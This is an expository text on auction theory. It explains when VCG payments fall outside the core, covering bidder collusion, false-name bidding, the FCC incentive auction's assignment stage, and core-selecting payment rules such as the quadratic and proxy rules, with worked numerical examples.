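In the simplest example, the auctioneer has one unit of a single divisible good. Bidders 1 and 2 value a quantity q at 4q − q²/2, and bidder 3 values it at 2q − q²/2. Here q is the change from what a bidder already owns, so a negative q is a sale. Because there is only one good, the substitutes condition holds trivially. The efficient outcome gives one unit each to bidders 1 and 2, and bidder 3 sells one unit. The total value is 3.5 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 4.5.

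Each bidder's marginal contribution is 0.75, since the best total without that bidder is 3.75. Bidders 1 and 2 therefore pay 2.75 each, and bidder 3 receives 3.25. The auctioneer buys a unit for 3.25 and resells it for 2.75, but its total revenue is still positive, at 2.25. The auctioneer and bidder 1 together get 3, but they would have 3.5 to share if the auctioneer gave its own unit to bidder 1, so they block the VCG outcome.

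Bidders 2 and 3 are complements here because one is a buyer and the other a seller. Bidder 2 adds 0.25 to the coalitional value when bidder 1 is the only other participant, but 0.75 when bidder 3 is also present. The duality proof fails because it relies on higher prices never helping a bidder. Bidder 3 can gain 0.125 by selling at a price of 2.5, and 1.125 at a price of 3.5.

The VCG outcome can also be in the core when goods are complements for some bidders. In another of Rostek and Yoder's examples, the auctioneer sells one unit each of two goods to three bidders. The goods are complements for bidder 1 and substitutes for the other two. All three bidders' values separate in the same way into a value for equal amounts of both goods and a value for swapping one good for the other. Nobody gains from a swap, so the auction works like a sale of a single good made up of equal amounts of both.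 The efficient allocation gives bidder 1 three sevenths of each good and each of the others two sevenths. No bidder sells anything, and the VCG outcome is in the core.

Rostek and Yoder generalise this into a sufficient condition with two parts. The goods can be described as a set of packages that every bidder regards as substitutes, and the efficient allocation gives each bidder a non-negative amount of every package. Both parts hold if bidders trade the goods off against one another in similar ways and would all pay the same for a little more of each good before the auction. In an ordinary sale no bidder can receive a negative amount, so only the substitutes part matters.

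If bidders differ too much, VCG payments can fall outside the core, even if the goods are substitutes for every bidder and the bidders have nothing to gain from trading with one another before the auction. In a third example, the auctioneer sells one unit of good 1 and none of good 2. The bidders substitute between the goods at very different rates, so the new supply of good 1 makes it worthwhile for them to trade good 2 among themselves. VCG in effect subsidises this trade, and the auctioneer and one of the bidders would do better without the others.

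Rostek and Yoder conclude that VCG payments are less likely to be in the core when an auction is meant to correct a poor existing allocation, as in the FCC's incentive auction, which moved spectrum from television stations to mobile carriers. The payments are more likely to be in the core when most of the gains come from new supply that the auctioneer brings to the market.

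## What goes wrong with VCG payments when submodularity fails

When the coalitional value function w is not submodular, honest bidding is still each bidder's best strategy under VCG, and the items still go to the bidders who value them most. But the seller may earn very little, and bidders may gain by coordinating their bids or bidding under false names. Ausubel and Milgrom describe four such weaknesses, all of which appear in the running example.

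### Low or zero revenue

Suppose two items are for sale. A wants only the pair and values it at 10, while B and C each value a single item at 10. B and C win, and B pays nothing because the most A and C can get in total is 10 whether or not B takes part. The same holds for C, so the seller earns nothing even though A bid 10 for the pair.

More generally, if b and c are each at most 10 and add up to more than 10, B pays 10 − c and C pays 10 − b. Revenue is 20 − (b + c), so it falls as the winners' values rise, while minimal core revenue stays at 10. As *Core-competitive Auctions* notes, VCG revenue can be arbitrarily far below the core minimum.

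For bidders like B and C, the VCG payment is the lowest bid that would still have won, given the other bids. With C bidding 10, B would have won with any bid above zero, and with B bidding 10, so would C. But if both had bid close to zero, A would have won. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) describes the same problem in auctions for a pod, a commercial break with several advertising slots. An auctioneer who wants to tell each bidder the lowest bid that would have won cannot simply report VCG payments, because if several bidders lower their bids to those amounts at once, they may all lose.

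Ausubel and Milgrom point out that the seller could have earned more by selling the two items as a single lot. Three bidders would then each have offered 10, and a second-price auction would have raised 10. But the lot would have been worth only 10 to its winner, while selling the items separately creates a value of 20.

Reserve prices are another partial remedy. Bünz, Lubin and Seuken (2022), in *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, note that reserves can raise revenue but cannot guarantee competitive revenue. With a reserve of 2 per item, B and C would pay 4 in total, still far less than A's bid. A reserve of 5 would bring in 10 here, but if b were 6 and c were 4.5, one item would go unsold even though C wanted it.

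Ausubel and Milgrom give a theorem that no auction that always allocates the items efficiently earns more on average than VCG. It assumes that bidders' values are independent, that losers neither pay nor receive anything, and that the set of possible valuations meets the same mild conditions as in the uniqueness theorem for VCG. Under these assumptions, a seller can earn more on average only by sometimes allocating the items inefficiently. However, VCG can still earn nothing in a particular auction.

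### Revenue that falls when a bidder enters

Suppose b is 9 and only A and B take part. A wins the pair and pays 9. If C enters and also values an item at 9, B and C win and pay 10 − 9 = 1 each, so revenue drops from 9 to 2. The total value rises from 10 to 18, and B's payoff rises from 0 to 8.

The table shows how revenue depends on C's value when b is 9.

| C's value for an item | Winners | VCG revenue | Minimal core revenue |
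|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | A, or B and C (a tie) | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | B and C | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | B and C | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | B and C | 2 | 10 |

As long as A wins, a higher bid from C increases the competition A faces and raises revenue. Once B and C win together, each further unit C bids lowers B's payment by one unit, while C's payment stays at 1.

The seller would therefore earn 7 more by turning C away, but total value would fall by 8. Day and Milgrom list this incentive to exclude qualified bidders as one of the faults of VCG that minimum-revenue core-selecting auctions avoid. In the example, minimal core revenue rises from 9 to 10 when C enters.

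The table also describes an auction in which C takes part from the start and raises its bid. Hartline (2026), in *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets*, calls VCG "infamously" non-monotone because a buyer's higher value for a bundle can lower total revenue. This can happen even when w is submodular. Suppose two bidders want one item each, both value item x at 10, and neither values item y. The winner of x pays 10. If one of them comes to value y at 10 as well, each wins an item and neither pays anything. Minimal core revenue also falls to zero, because the two bidders no longer compete. Ausubel and Milgrom include revenue that falls as bids rise among the weaknesses that goods substitutes remove, but this example shows that the condition removes only the fall caused by a new bidder entering.

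### Losing bidders who collude

In the (4, 3) case, A wins the pair for 7 when everyone bids honestly. If B and C instead agree to bid 10 each, they win and each pays 10 − 10 = 0. B gains 4 and C gains 3, while A loses its surplus of 3 and the seller loses 7. The total value of the allocation falls from 10 to 7.

The scheme works because B's bid determines what C pays, and C's bid determines what B pays. If B and C win with bids of at most 10 each, B pays 10 minus C's bid, so B gains only if C bids more than 6. Likewise, C gains only if B bids more than 7.

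Once C bids 10, B gets its item free and cannot gain by breaking the agreement. If B returned to its honest bid of 4, it would still win for nothing, but C would have to pay 6 for an item worth 3 to it. The agreement therefore depends on each bidder keeping up a high bid that helps only the other. Losers in a second-price auction for one item have no such scheme, because whichever of them displaces the winner must pay at least the winner's bid, which is more than the item is worth to any loser.

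Submodularity of w at the true values (4, 3) does not prevent this collusion, because the auctioneer works with the bids (10, 10), where submodularity fails. To rule out such collusion, the auctioneer needs to know something about every bid that bidders could plausibly submit. Core payments for the bids (10, 10) would total at least 10, which is more than the 7 that the items are worth to B and C.

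Some laboratory evidence suggests that bidders attempt such schemes. Bünz and colleagues report an experiment, published by Marszalec in 2018, that compared VCG with three core-selecting payment rules. Efficiency was relatively low under VCG, possibly because bidders tried to collude. It was higher under the core-selecting rules, even when bidders did not follow the equilibrium strategies. This is only indirect evidence of collusion, because efficiency can also fall when bidders misunderstand a rule.

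### One bidder under several names

Now a single bidder M replaces B and C, and values one item at 4 and the pair at 7. If M bids honestly, A wins the pair. But if the auctioneer cannot tell who is behind each bid, M can register under two names and bid 10 for one item under each name. M then wins both items, pays nothing and gains 7.

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara first studied this practice, in internet auctions, and called it false-name bidding. A bidder can do it without a partner. The auction here has only two real bidders, so w is submodular whatever their values, and checking submodularity at the true values would not reveal the danger.

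A bidder who would win honestly can also use false names to pay less. If M valued each item at 10 and the pair at 20, it would win both items in its own name and pay 10. Under two names, it would win both and pay nothing.

Ausubel and Milgrom also conclude that VCG can discourage firms from merging even when a merger would create value. If B and C each value an item at 10, they pay nothing as separate firms. If they merge before the auction, the merged firm pays 10, so merging is profitable only if it makes the pair of items worth at least 10 more to them.

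### The theorem that links the failures

All four failures depend on A wanting only the pair. Ausubel and Milgrom change their version of the example so that this bidder also accepts single items, and the problems disappear. Suppose A values each item at 5 and the pair at 10. With b = c = 10, B and C pay 5 each, and revenue is 10. With b = 9, C's entry at 9 raises revenue from 5 to 10. In the (4, 3) case, if B and C both bid 10, each would pay 5, which is more than its item is worth. M would pay 10 under its two names for a pair worth 7.

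Ausubel and Milgrom prove a general result for auctions with one unit of each item. As in their theorem on the core, V is the set of possible valuations and contains every additive one. The following are then equivalent:

1. Goods are substitutes under every valuation in V.
2. For every combination of valuations from V, the entry of another bidder never raises an existing bidder's payoff and never lowers the seller's revenue.
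3. For every combination of valuations from V, no bidder gains by using several names.
4. For every combination of valuations from V, no group of losing bidders gains by changing its bids together.

When bidders' valuations satisfy the goods substitutes condition, w is submodular, so no existing bidder's payoff rises when others enter. The new bidders' payoffs sum to at most the value they add, by the same argument that shows VCG payments are in the core. The seller gets the rest of the total value, so the seller's payoff cannot fall.

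The proof for false names and collusion uses a lower bound on each payment. Let G be the set of false names, or the group of colluding losers, and call all other bidders outsiders. For any set of items S, let g(S) be the largest total value that the outsiders can get from S. Suppose member k of the group wins package Xₖ, and let Y be the items left after the group takes its packages.

1. If k dropped out, the auctioneer could hand Xₖ to the outsiders and leave the rest of the group's packages alone. The other bidders' total would rise by g(Y ∪ Xₖ) − g(Y). The best reallocation does at least as well, so k's VCG payment is at least this amount.
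2. If goods are substitutes for every outsider, they are also substitutes for the outsiders taken together, which makes g submodular. The outsiders therefore gain at least as much from Xₖ when they have only Y as they would if they already had more items.

So k pays at least g(all items) − g(all items except Xₖ). This is the opportunity cost of Xₖ, the value the outsiders would lose by giving it up if they held all the items.

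To apply the bound to false names, we return the packages to the outsiders one at a time. By the two steps, each name pays at least what its package adds when it is returned. These additions sum to g(all items) − g(Y), which is what a single bidder would pay for all the packages in its own name, so splitting into several names never lowers the price. By the same comparison, two firms that merge never pay more than they would separately for the same packages, so the disincentive to merge also disappears.

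When the colluders are all losers, the honest winners are all outsiders, so g(all items) equals w(N). If Xₖ were worth more to k than its opportunity cost, giving it to k would produce a total value above w(N), which is impossible. So every colluding loser pays at least what its package is worth to it.

The running example shows where the proof needs the goods to be substitutes. In it, M bids under two names, A is the only outsider, and g is 0 for one item and 10 for the pair. Each name pays what A would gain from getting back that name's item while the other name keeps the second, which is 0. Getting both items back would be worth 10 to A, but the two payments total 0. If A instead valued each item at 5 and the pair at 10, each name would pay 5, and the payments would cover the full 10.

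The bound depends only on the outsiders' valuations. A bidder content with single items can use false names to exploit a rival who needs both, but a bidder like A, who needs the whole pair, cannot exploit bidders like B and C this way.

The converse uses the construction that put VCG payments outside the core, in which additive bidders value the items at prices where a bidder without substitutes preferences is about to drop two of them together. For A, these prices can be 5 and 5, so let bidder J value each item at 5 and the pair at 10. If J bids honestly, its payoff is zero, because A would also pay 10 for the pair. But J can also bid 10 for the first item under a second name. J then wins the first item under the second name, paying 10 − 5 = 5, and the second item under its own name, paying 10 − 10 = 0, so it gets a pair worth 10 for 5.

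This construction also shows failures with entry and collusion. If the second name belonged to a real entrant who valued the first item at 10, its entry would reduce revenue from 10 to 5. If the name belonged to a losing bidder who valued that item at only 5, that bidder would break even by bidding 10, and J would gain 5 that the two could share. Three potential bidders are enough to show the failures with entry and false names, and four are enough for collusion among losers.

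The substitutes condition doesn't prevent collusion by groups that include a winner. In the (4, 3) case, A could pay C to bid nothing, which would lower A's payment from 7 to 4. The highest bidder in a single-item auction can make a similar deal with the second highest. The condition also doesn't ensure that bidders pay the same price for identical items. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder offers 12 for one unit and 13 for two, and the other offers 12 for one unit and 20 for two. Each wins one unit, but the first pays 8 and the second pays 1.

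### The assignment stage of the US incentive auction

The best field evidence on how often these failures occur, and how much they cost, comes from the VCG assignment stage of the FCC's incentive auction. In the main stage, carriers bought quantities of interchangeable frequency blocks in each area, without knowing which ones they would get. In the assignment stage, every winner of several blocks was guaranteed adjoining ones.

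In *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (2017), Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov, who all worked on the auction's design, give the bids behind the zero payments around DeKalb and Kenosha. Of the seven blocks, labelled A to G, Dish Network had one, and T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular had three each. The table lists the three best assignments, with bids in millions of dollars.

| Dish Network | T-Mobile | U.S. Cellular | Total |
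|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | BCD: 3.5 | EFG: 8.7 | 12.2 |
| D: 0 | ABC: 0.4 | EFG: 8.7 | 9.1 |
| G: 0.237 | ABC: 0.4 | DEF: 4.0 | 4.637 |

The first assignment won. If U.S. Cellular's bids are set to zero but it keeps its right to three adjoining blocks, the best total for the other two bidders is still 3.5, with T-Mobile on BCD, so U.S. Cellular's VCG payment is zero. If T-Mobile's bids are set to zero instead, the best total for the others is still 8.7, so T-Mobile also pays nothing. If both carriers' bids were zero, Dish would get block G, so the core requires the two carriers together to pay at least Dish's bid for that block.

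The running example with b = c = 10 follows the same pattern. Dish wanted only one block, but giving it G would have moved both T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular to blocks they valued less. Dish therefore competed with both carriers, as A competes with B and C, and either carrier's bid alone was enough to keep Dish out.

Ausubel and colleagues treat the bids as true values and find VCG payments outside the core in 38 of the 228 assignment auctions, or one in six. These include the three areas that raised no revenue, which they believed were the first zero-revenue outcomes of this kind observed in practice.

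The sums were small, however. With the same bids, a core rule would have raised the assignment stage's revenue from $135.9 million to $140.3 million, or about 3.25%. The assignment stage brought in only about 0.7% of what the carriers paid, because they regarded the blocks as nearly equivalent, and 18 of the 50 winners did not bid in it. The actual gain could have been smaller, since bidders can profit from misreporting under a core rule. VCG payments could fall much further short in a main stage where licences complement one another, but the assignment stage results can't show whether they would.

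The FCC chose VCG to encourage carriers to bid their true values. In its 2019 guide to the assignment phase of Auction 102, a later spectrum sale, the FCC likewise explains that it uses a second-price type of rule because it makes bidding strategy simpler. But a core rule would also have kept payments low, so Ausubel and colleagues suggest a further reason, that the FCC wanted the assignment stage to be cheap.

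The FCC could complete its purchase of spectrum from television stations only if the main stage raised enough money, and revenue from the assignment stage did not count. Carriers who expected to get their preferred frequencies cheaply could afford to bid more in the main stage. This may have mattered, because the main stage only narrowly met one of its targets, an average price of $1.25 per megahertz per person covered in the 40 largest areas. The final price was $1.27. If the main stage had missed the target, the FCC would have had to continue the auction with less spectrum to sell.

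VCG created another problem, since a losing bid can raise a rival's payment at no cost to the bidder. A carrier that knew its rivals' positions could have used such bids to harm them, so the FCC hid which assignments were possible. For example, if one carrier had won four blocks and another three, the first could receive only ABCD or DEFG. The FCC also let it bid on BCDE and CDEF, so that it could not work out how many rivals it had or how many blocks each had won. Carriers therefore had to value some assignments that they could never receive. Ausubel and colleagues consider this burden reasonable under VCG but probably less necessary under a core rule.

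## How minimal core payments are chosen when they exceed VCG payments

An auctioneer who replaces VCG payments with minimal core payments usually has many to choose from. In the (6, 6) case, B and C can split the total of 10 in any way, as long as each pays between 4 and 6.

The most common choice is the minimal core point nearest to the VCG payments. The point nearest to (4, 4) on the line between (4, 6) and (6, 4) is (5, 5), so B and C share the extra 2 equally. Robert Day and Peter Cramton proposed this method in 2012. It is called the quadratic rule because it minimises the sum of squared differences from the VCG payments. The split affects bidding as well as fairness, since bidders who know how the auctioneer will divide the total can adjust their bids to pay less of it.

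### Minimal total payments and bidder-optimal payments

All bidder-optimal core points have the same total payment when there are two winners, but their totals can differ when there are three. Suppose three items are for sale, and winners 1, 2 and 3 each value only the item with their own number, at 2. One losing bidder offers 3 for items 1 and 2 together, and another offers 3 for items 1 and 3 together.

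Without winner 1, the best allocation gives items 1 and 2 to the first loser and item 3 to winner 3, for a total of 5. When winner 1 takes part, the other two winners get a total of 4, so winner 1's VCG payment is 1. By the same calculation, winners 2 and 3 each have a VCG payment of 1. But the core requires winners 1 and 2 to pay at least 3 together, and the same for winners 1 and 3.

Winner 1's payment counts towards both requirements, so charging winner 1 as much as possible gives the lowest total. The only minimal core payments are (2, 1, 1), which total 4. The payments (1, 2, 2) total 5, but they are also bidder-optimal, because winners 2 and 3 can pay less only if winner 1 pays more. Every point on the line between these two is also bidder-optimal.

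Winner 1 gets no surplus at (2, 1, 1) and would prefer (1, 2, 2), so minimising the total payment is not obviously the right choice. Day and Raghavan (2005) give two arguments for it in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*.

If the others bid honestly, the most a bidder can gain by misreporting is the difference between its core payment and its VCG payment at honest bids. Any core rule charges a bidder at least its VCG payment for the same bids, so a misreport earns it no more than the same misreport would under VCG, where no misreport does better than honest bidding. The bidder can get almost all of this gain by bidding just above its VCG payment for the package it wins and nothing for any other, since it still wins and never pays more than it bid.

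The winners' largest possible gains therefore add up to core revenue minus VCG revenue, so minimising revenue minimises this sum. The sum is 1 at (2, 1, 1) and 2 at (1, 2, 2). An auctioneer might care more about the largest gain any single bidder could make. The payments (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) limit each winner's gain to 0.5, but the three gains then sum to 1.5. Day and Raghavan minimise the total first and use the largest individual gain only to choose among the remaining points.

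The other argument is about side payments. If the auctioneer charges (1, 2, 2), the winners can agree to bid exactly (2, 1, 1) and then pay those amounts. Winners 2 and 3 save 1 each and can give winner 1 0.75 each, so all three are better off. After these transfers, winners 1 and 2 have paid only 2.25 between them, although the first loser would have paid 3 for their items. If the auctioneer already charges (2, 1, 1), the winners have no reason to make this deal.

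But it does not prevent every deal. Winner 1 could bid 3 for an item worth 2 to it, and the other two could then win with bids close to zero. The three would pay about 3 in total instead of 4, and winners 2 and 3 could compensate winner 1 out of their savings. I find the argument about misreporting stronger, although it considers only one bidder at a time and assumes the bidder knows what the others will bid.

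### Adding violated constraints one at a time

The core has one constraint for every group of bidders, and 30 bidders form more than a billion groups. Writing down each constraint requires the auctioneer to find the best allocation for its group. To avoid listing every constraint, Day and Raghavan start from the VCG payments and look for the group whose constraint those payments violate most. They add that constraint, recalculate the payments and search again.

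To find this group, the auctioneer lowers each winner's bids by its current surplus, leaves the losers' bids unchanged and solves the original allocation problem again. A winner would join a blocking coalition only if it kept at least its current surplus, so the most it would offer for any package is its bid minus that surplus. If the value of the new allocation exceeds the winners' total current payments, the bidders who win packages in it form a blocking coalition.

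In the example with three winners, the steps are as follows.

1. At the VCG payments (1, 1, 1), each winner has a surplus of 1, so its altered bid is 1. Giving items 1 and 2 to the first loser and item 3 to winner 3 yields 3 + 1 = 4, which is more than the 3 that the winners pay. Winner 3 belongs to this coalition, so the other two winners must make up the difference, and the new constraint is p₁ + p₂ ≥ 3.
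2. The smallest total is now 4, and the point nearest to VCG with this total is (1.5, 1.5, 1). These are also the new altered bids. Giving items 1 and 3 to the second loser and item 2 to winner 2 yields 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, which is more than 4. The new constraint is p₁ + p₃ ≥ 3.
3. The only payments that satisfy both constraints with a total of 4 are (2, 1, 1). The best allocation with these altered bids is worth 4, so no coalition objects and the search ends.

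Five bidders form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one, but the auctioneer needed only two constraints. The procedure always ends because there are finitely many constraints and paying the full bids satisfies all of them.

Choosing the constraints well can save further rounds. In an example from Bünz, Seuken and Lubin's *A Faster Core Constraint Generation Algorithm for Combinatorial Auctions*, three winners bid 10 each for items A, B and C respectively, and a loser bids 6 for A and B together. The loser alone and the loser with the third winner are equally strong blocking coalitions. Using the loser alone requires all three winners to pay at least 6 in total, and the next payments are (2, 2, 2). The loser does not want item C, so its bid does not conflict with the third winner's. Leaving that winner out gives the constraint p₁ + p₂ ≥ 6, which leads directly to the final payments, (3, 3,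 0). The paper's faster algorithm drops from each constraint every winner whose package does not conflict with the blocking allocation.

The calculation is manageable at the scale of many real auctions. In simulated auctions with 64 or 128 items and 250 or 500 bids, *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* reports that finding the quadratic payments typically took 1.7 seconds once the VCG payments were known, and just under nine minutes in the worst case.

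### Ways to divide the total

The rules differ only when B and C have different values, since (5, 5) is the natural split when their values are equal. *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2010) compares several rules for a case that corresponds to b = 6 and c = 8, with A still bidding 10 for the pair.

| Rule | How the auctioneer sets the payments | B pays | C pays |
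|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Each pays what its presence costs the others | 2 | 4 |
| Quadratic | Minimal core point nearest to the VCG payments | 4 | 6 |
| Proxy | Equal payments, unless one winner's bid is too low | 5 | 5 |
| Proportional | Both bids scaled down by the same factor | 4.29 | 5.71 |
| Nearest-bid | Minimal core point nearest to the bids | 4 | 6 |
| Pay-as-bid | Each pays its full bid | 6 | 8 |

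The proxy rule is named after an ascending auction in which software agents bid for the bidders. Pay-as-bid payments are in the core but not minimal. The four rules between VCG and pay-as-bid all raise 10.

The auctioneer can also vary how much of the difference between VCG and core revenue each winner pays. In a 2019 spectrum auction, Canada's government used the quadratic rule with weights based on reserve prices, so winners of items with higher reserve prices paid a larger share. Bünz and colleagues note that bidders cannot manipulate reserve prices.

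### What bidders gain by shading

Bidding less than one's true value is called shading. Under the quadratic rule, if A bids 10 and B and C win with bids of at most 10 each, B pays

5 + (B's bid − C's bid)/2.

B therefore saves half of whatever it cuts from its bid, as long as it still wins. In the (6, 6) case, B pays 5 if both bid honestly. If B bids 5 instead, the two bids total 11, which still beats A's 10, and B pays only 4.5. If B bids just above 4, it pays just above 4 and saves almost 1, the most it can save.

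C can do the same, and neither knows how much the other is shading. If both bid 4.9, A wins the pair and pays their combined bid of 9.8. B and C each lose the surplus of 1 they would have had by bidding honestly, and the total value of the allocation falls from 12 to 10. The outcome is in the core of the reported values but not of the true ones, because B and C would have been willing to pay up to 12 together.

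Equal payments weaken the incentive to shade bids slightly. Under the proxy rule, B pays 5 whether it bids 6, 5.5 or 5, because the equal split does not depend on its bid. B saves money only by bidding less than 5, and its largest possible gain is still 1. Aytek Erdil and Paul Klemperer argued in 2010 for choosing payments using a reference point that does not depend on the winners' bids, so that small misreports bring little or no benefit.

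When bidders know one another's values, shading need not cause inefficiency. *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions* (Milgrom and Day, 2007) shows that, whatever the others bid, a bidder has a best reply that lowers its bids for all packages by the same amount, called a truncation report. It also shows that every bidder-optimal core point is the outcome of some full-information equilibrium in truncation reports. In the (6, 6) case, B and C can both bid 5, or one can bid 4 and the other 6. Neither can then lower its bid without losing, and the allocation is still efficient if the auctioneer breaks the tie with A in favour of B and C. Inefficiency arises when bidders have to guess how far they can safely lower their bids.

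### Why no core rule makes honest bidding optimal

No split eliminates the incentive to shade. The theorem of Green, Laffont and Holmström implies that an auction must charge VCG payments if it makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy and always produces a core outcome. VCG payments are outside the core for some values, such as (6, 6), so no such auction exists if bidders may have any values. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published this impossibility result in 2010.

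An auctioneer might settle for a weaker requirement than dominant strategies, such as Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each bidder does what is best on average, given how the others' values are distributed and how they bid. Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, prove that VCG is still the only option under this weaker requirement. The theorem covers auctions in which bidders do not bid their true values, as long as the outcome is in the core of the true values.

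The proof compares a bidder's payoff in such an auction with its VCG payoff.

1. For every combination of values, the bidder's VCG payoff is the most it can get in the core, so its payoff in the auction is never higher.
2. If bidders' values are independent of one another, two auctions that allocate the items in the same way give a bidder the same average payoff, provided a bidder with zero values gets the same in both. Core outcomes and VCG outcomes are both efficient, and a bidder with zero values gets zero in both.
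3. The bidder's payoff is therefore never above its VCG payoff and is equal to it on average, so the two must be equal for almost every combination of values.

If the possible valuations include all additive ones, then by the Ausubel and Milgrom theorem discussed earlier, a core outcome is then possible for all values only if goods are substitutes for every bidder. Even if they are, VCG is the only core outcome the auctioneer can choose. The theorem does not refute Day and Milgrom's argument for core payments, because that argument is only about the offers the seller has received.

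### What the auctioneer can do with knowledge about the bidders

The impossibility result assumes that any bidder's values could be zero. An auctioneer often knows more than this, and Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm show what changes when it does. They build on an auction that replaces the question of what would happen without bidder i by the question of what would happen if i had the lowest values consistent with the auctioneer's knowledge. Bidder i pays

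the smallest possible total value, given what the auctioneer knows about i − the value that the others receive.

These are called weakest-type payments. If the auctioneer knows nothing about the bidders, the weakest possible bidder has zero values and the payments equal VCG payments. Bidding honestly is a dominant strategy for the same reason as under VCG.

Suppose the auctioneer in the (6, 6) case knows that B and C each value an item at 5 or more. If B's value were only 5, the highest total value would be 5 + 6 = 11. C's value is 6, so B pays 11 − 6 = 5. C also pays 5, and the total of 10 puts the payments in the core. If A's value is certain to be at most 10, B and C should always win, and the auctioneer is in effect offering them the items at 5 each. If the auctioneer knows only that B and C each value an item at 4.5 or more, each pays 4.5, and the total of 9 is too low for the core.

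Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm prove that an auction with truthful bidding can produce a core outcome only if the weakest-type payments are in the core. If they are, there may be infinitely many such auctions, since some payments can be lower without violating any core constraint. If the weakest-type payments are not in the core, Prasad and colleagues propose choosing the core payments with the smallest total among those at least as high as the weakest-type payments. This minimises the total that bidders can gain from misreports consistent with what the auctioneer knows.

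In one example, three winners each bid 20 for one item, and VCG charges each of them 10. The minimal core total is 41, and the quadratic rule charges (14, 14, 13), so the winners' possible gains from misreporting sum to 11. If the auctioneer knows that the second winner's value is at least 17 and the third's is at least 15, the weakest-type payments are (10, 17, 15), and the nearest point that satisfies the core constraints is (11, 17, 15). Revenue rises only from 41 to 43, but the sum of possible gains falls from 11 to 1.

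This helps more when the auctioneer has better information. In the simulations, weakest-type payments were in the core and VCG payments were outside it in only 2% of auctions when the auctioneer had one piece of information about each bidder, and in 4.2% when it had sixteen. Information therefore usually reduced the incentive to misreport without removing it. The simulations also assumed that the information was correct. If B's value were really 4.5 but the auctioneer believed it was at least 5, B would face a price of 5 and would do better to stay out.

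### Equilibrium bids with two local bidders and one global bidder

To find out how much harm shading does, economists have worked out equilibrium bids in a version of the running example where bidders don't know each other's values. Two local bidders each want one item, and a global bidder wants only the pair. In the standard version, the values are independent, with each local value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the global value uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Under every rule considered here except pay-as-bid, the global bidder pays the sum of the local bids when it wins, so it bids honestly.

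Under the quadratic rule, a local bidder with value v who is considering a slightly higher bid than b weighs two effects:

- The higher bid may turn a loss into a win. At the point where the local bidders just beat the global bidder, each pays its full bid, so winning there is worth v − b.
- The higher bid raises the bidder's payment by half the increase if it would have won anyway and the global bid is above b. If the global bid is below b, the other local bidder's VCG payment is already zero and the higher bid changes nothing.

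Because the global bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the two effects balance when v − b equals half of the other local bidder's average bid. This amount is the same for every v, so each local bidder subtracts a constant k from its value and bids zero if its value is below k. The average bid is then (1 − k)²/2, so k = (1 − k)²/4, which gives k = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17.

Bünz and colleagues report that this shading reduces the total value of the allocation to 98.03% of the maximum and revenue to 91.30% of what VCG would raise. So although the quadratic rule raises more than VCG from the same bids whenever VCG payments are outside the core, it raises less on average once bidders respond to it. Goeree and Lien also found that its outcomes are on average further from the true core than VCG outcomes.

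Ausubel and Baranov allow the two local bidders' values to be correlated. The values are identical with probability γ and independent otherwise, but neither local bidder knows which. This is plausible for spectrum, since two regional carriers may have similar businesses and demand forecasts. The table compares equilibrium results for independent values (γ = 0) and identical values (γ = 1).

| Rule | Average revenue, independent | Average revenue, identical | Right side wins, independent | Right side wins, identical |
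|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.583 | 0.500 | 100% | 100% |
| Quadratic | 0.533 | 0.519 | 84% | 83% |
| Proxy | 0.536 | 0.667 | 87% | 100% |

With independent values, VCG raises 9% more revenue than the proxy rule, the better of the two core rules in the table, and the side with the higher total value wins 15% more often. The loss in total value under the proxy rule is much smaller than one might expect from the 15%, because the lower-value side wins only when the two sides' values are close.

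When the two local bidders have identical values, the proxy rule raises 33% more revenue than VCG and is just as efficient. The local bidders submit the same bid and split the global bid equally when they win. Neither can change its payment by bidding slightly less, so both bid truthfully. The outcome is therefore always in the core for the bidders' true values, even when VCG payments are not. This is consistent with Goeree and Lien's theorem, which assumes independent values. VCG revenue is lower than with independent values because the global bidder tends to win when both local values are low, and it pays their sum.

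The quadratic rule benefits much less from correlation. If both local bidders have the value v, the same balance of effects leads each to bid two thirds of v. The rule's revenue is then only slightly above VCG's, and the side with the lower total value still wins in one auction out of six. The 2020 version of *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information* concludes that core rules can bring outcomes closer to the true core than VCG does when values are correlated. How much this favours a core rule in practice depends on which rule the auctioneer uses and whether the bidders who need to win together have similar values.

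### A search through 366 rules

Most of these studies examine a few rules, because researchers must derive each equilibrium separately. Bünz and colleagues instead used an algorithm that finds approximate equilibria numerically. They described each rule by a reference point, weights that determine which winners' payments stay closest to it, and a number that strengthens or weakens the weights. This gave 366 rules, all of which choose minimal core payments. They tested the rules in 29 versions of the model with two local bidders and one global bidder, varying the distribution of values and the correlation between them.

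In the standard version with independent uniform values, the best rule improved on the quadratic rule by only 0.29% in efficiency and 1.43% in revenue. The differences were larger when values were correlated and local values were concentrated near the top of their range. In one such setting, a different rule increased efficiency by 3.99% and revenue by 10.02%. Seven rules beat the quadratic rule on efficiency, revenue and closeness to honest bidding in all 29 settings. All seven use reference points based on the Shapley value, which is the average of what a bidder adds across every order in which the bidders could join. The Shapley value is hard to compute in large auctions.

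A simpler alternative is to choose the minimal core payments nearest to zero. With two local bidders, this gives the same equal split as the proxy rule. Averaged over the 29 settings, the nearest-to-zero rule raised efficiency by 0.87% and revenue by 6.82% compared with the quadratic rule, and brought bids 13.42% closer to true values.

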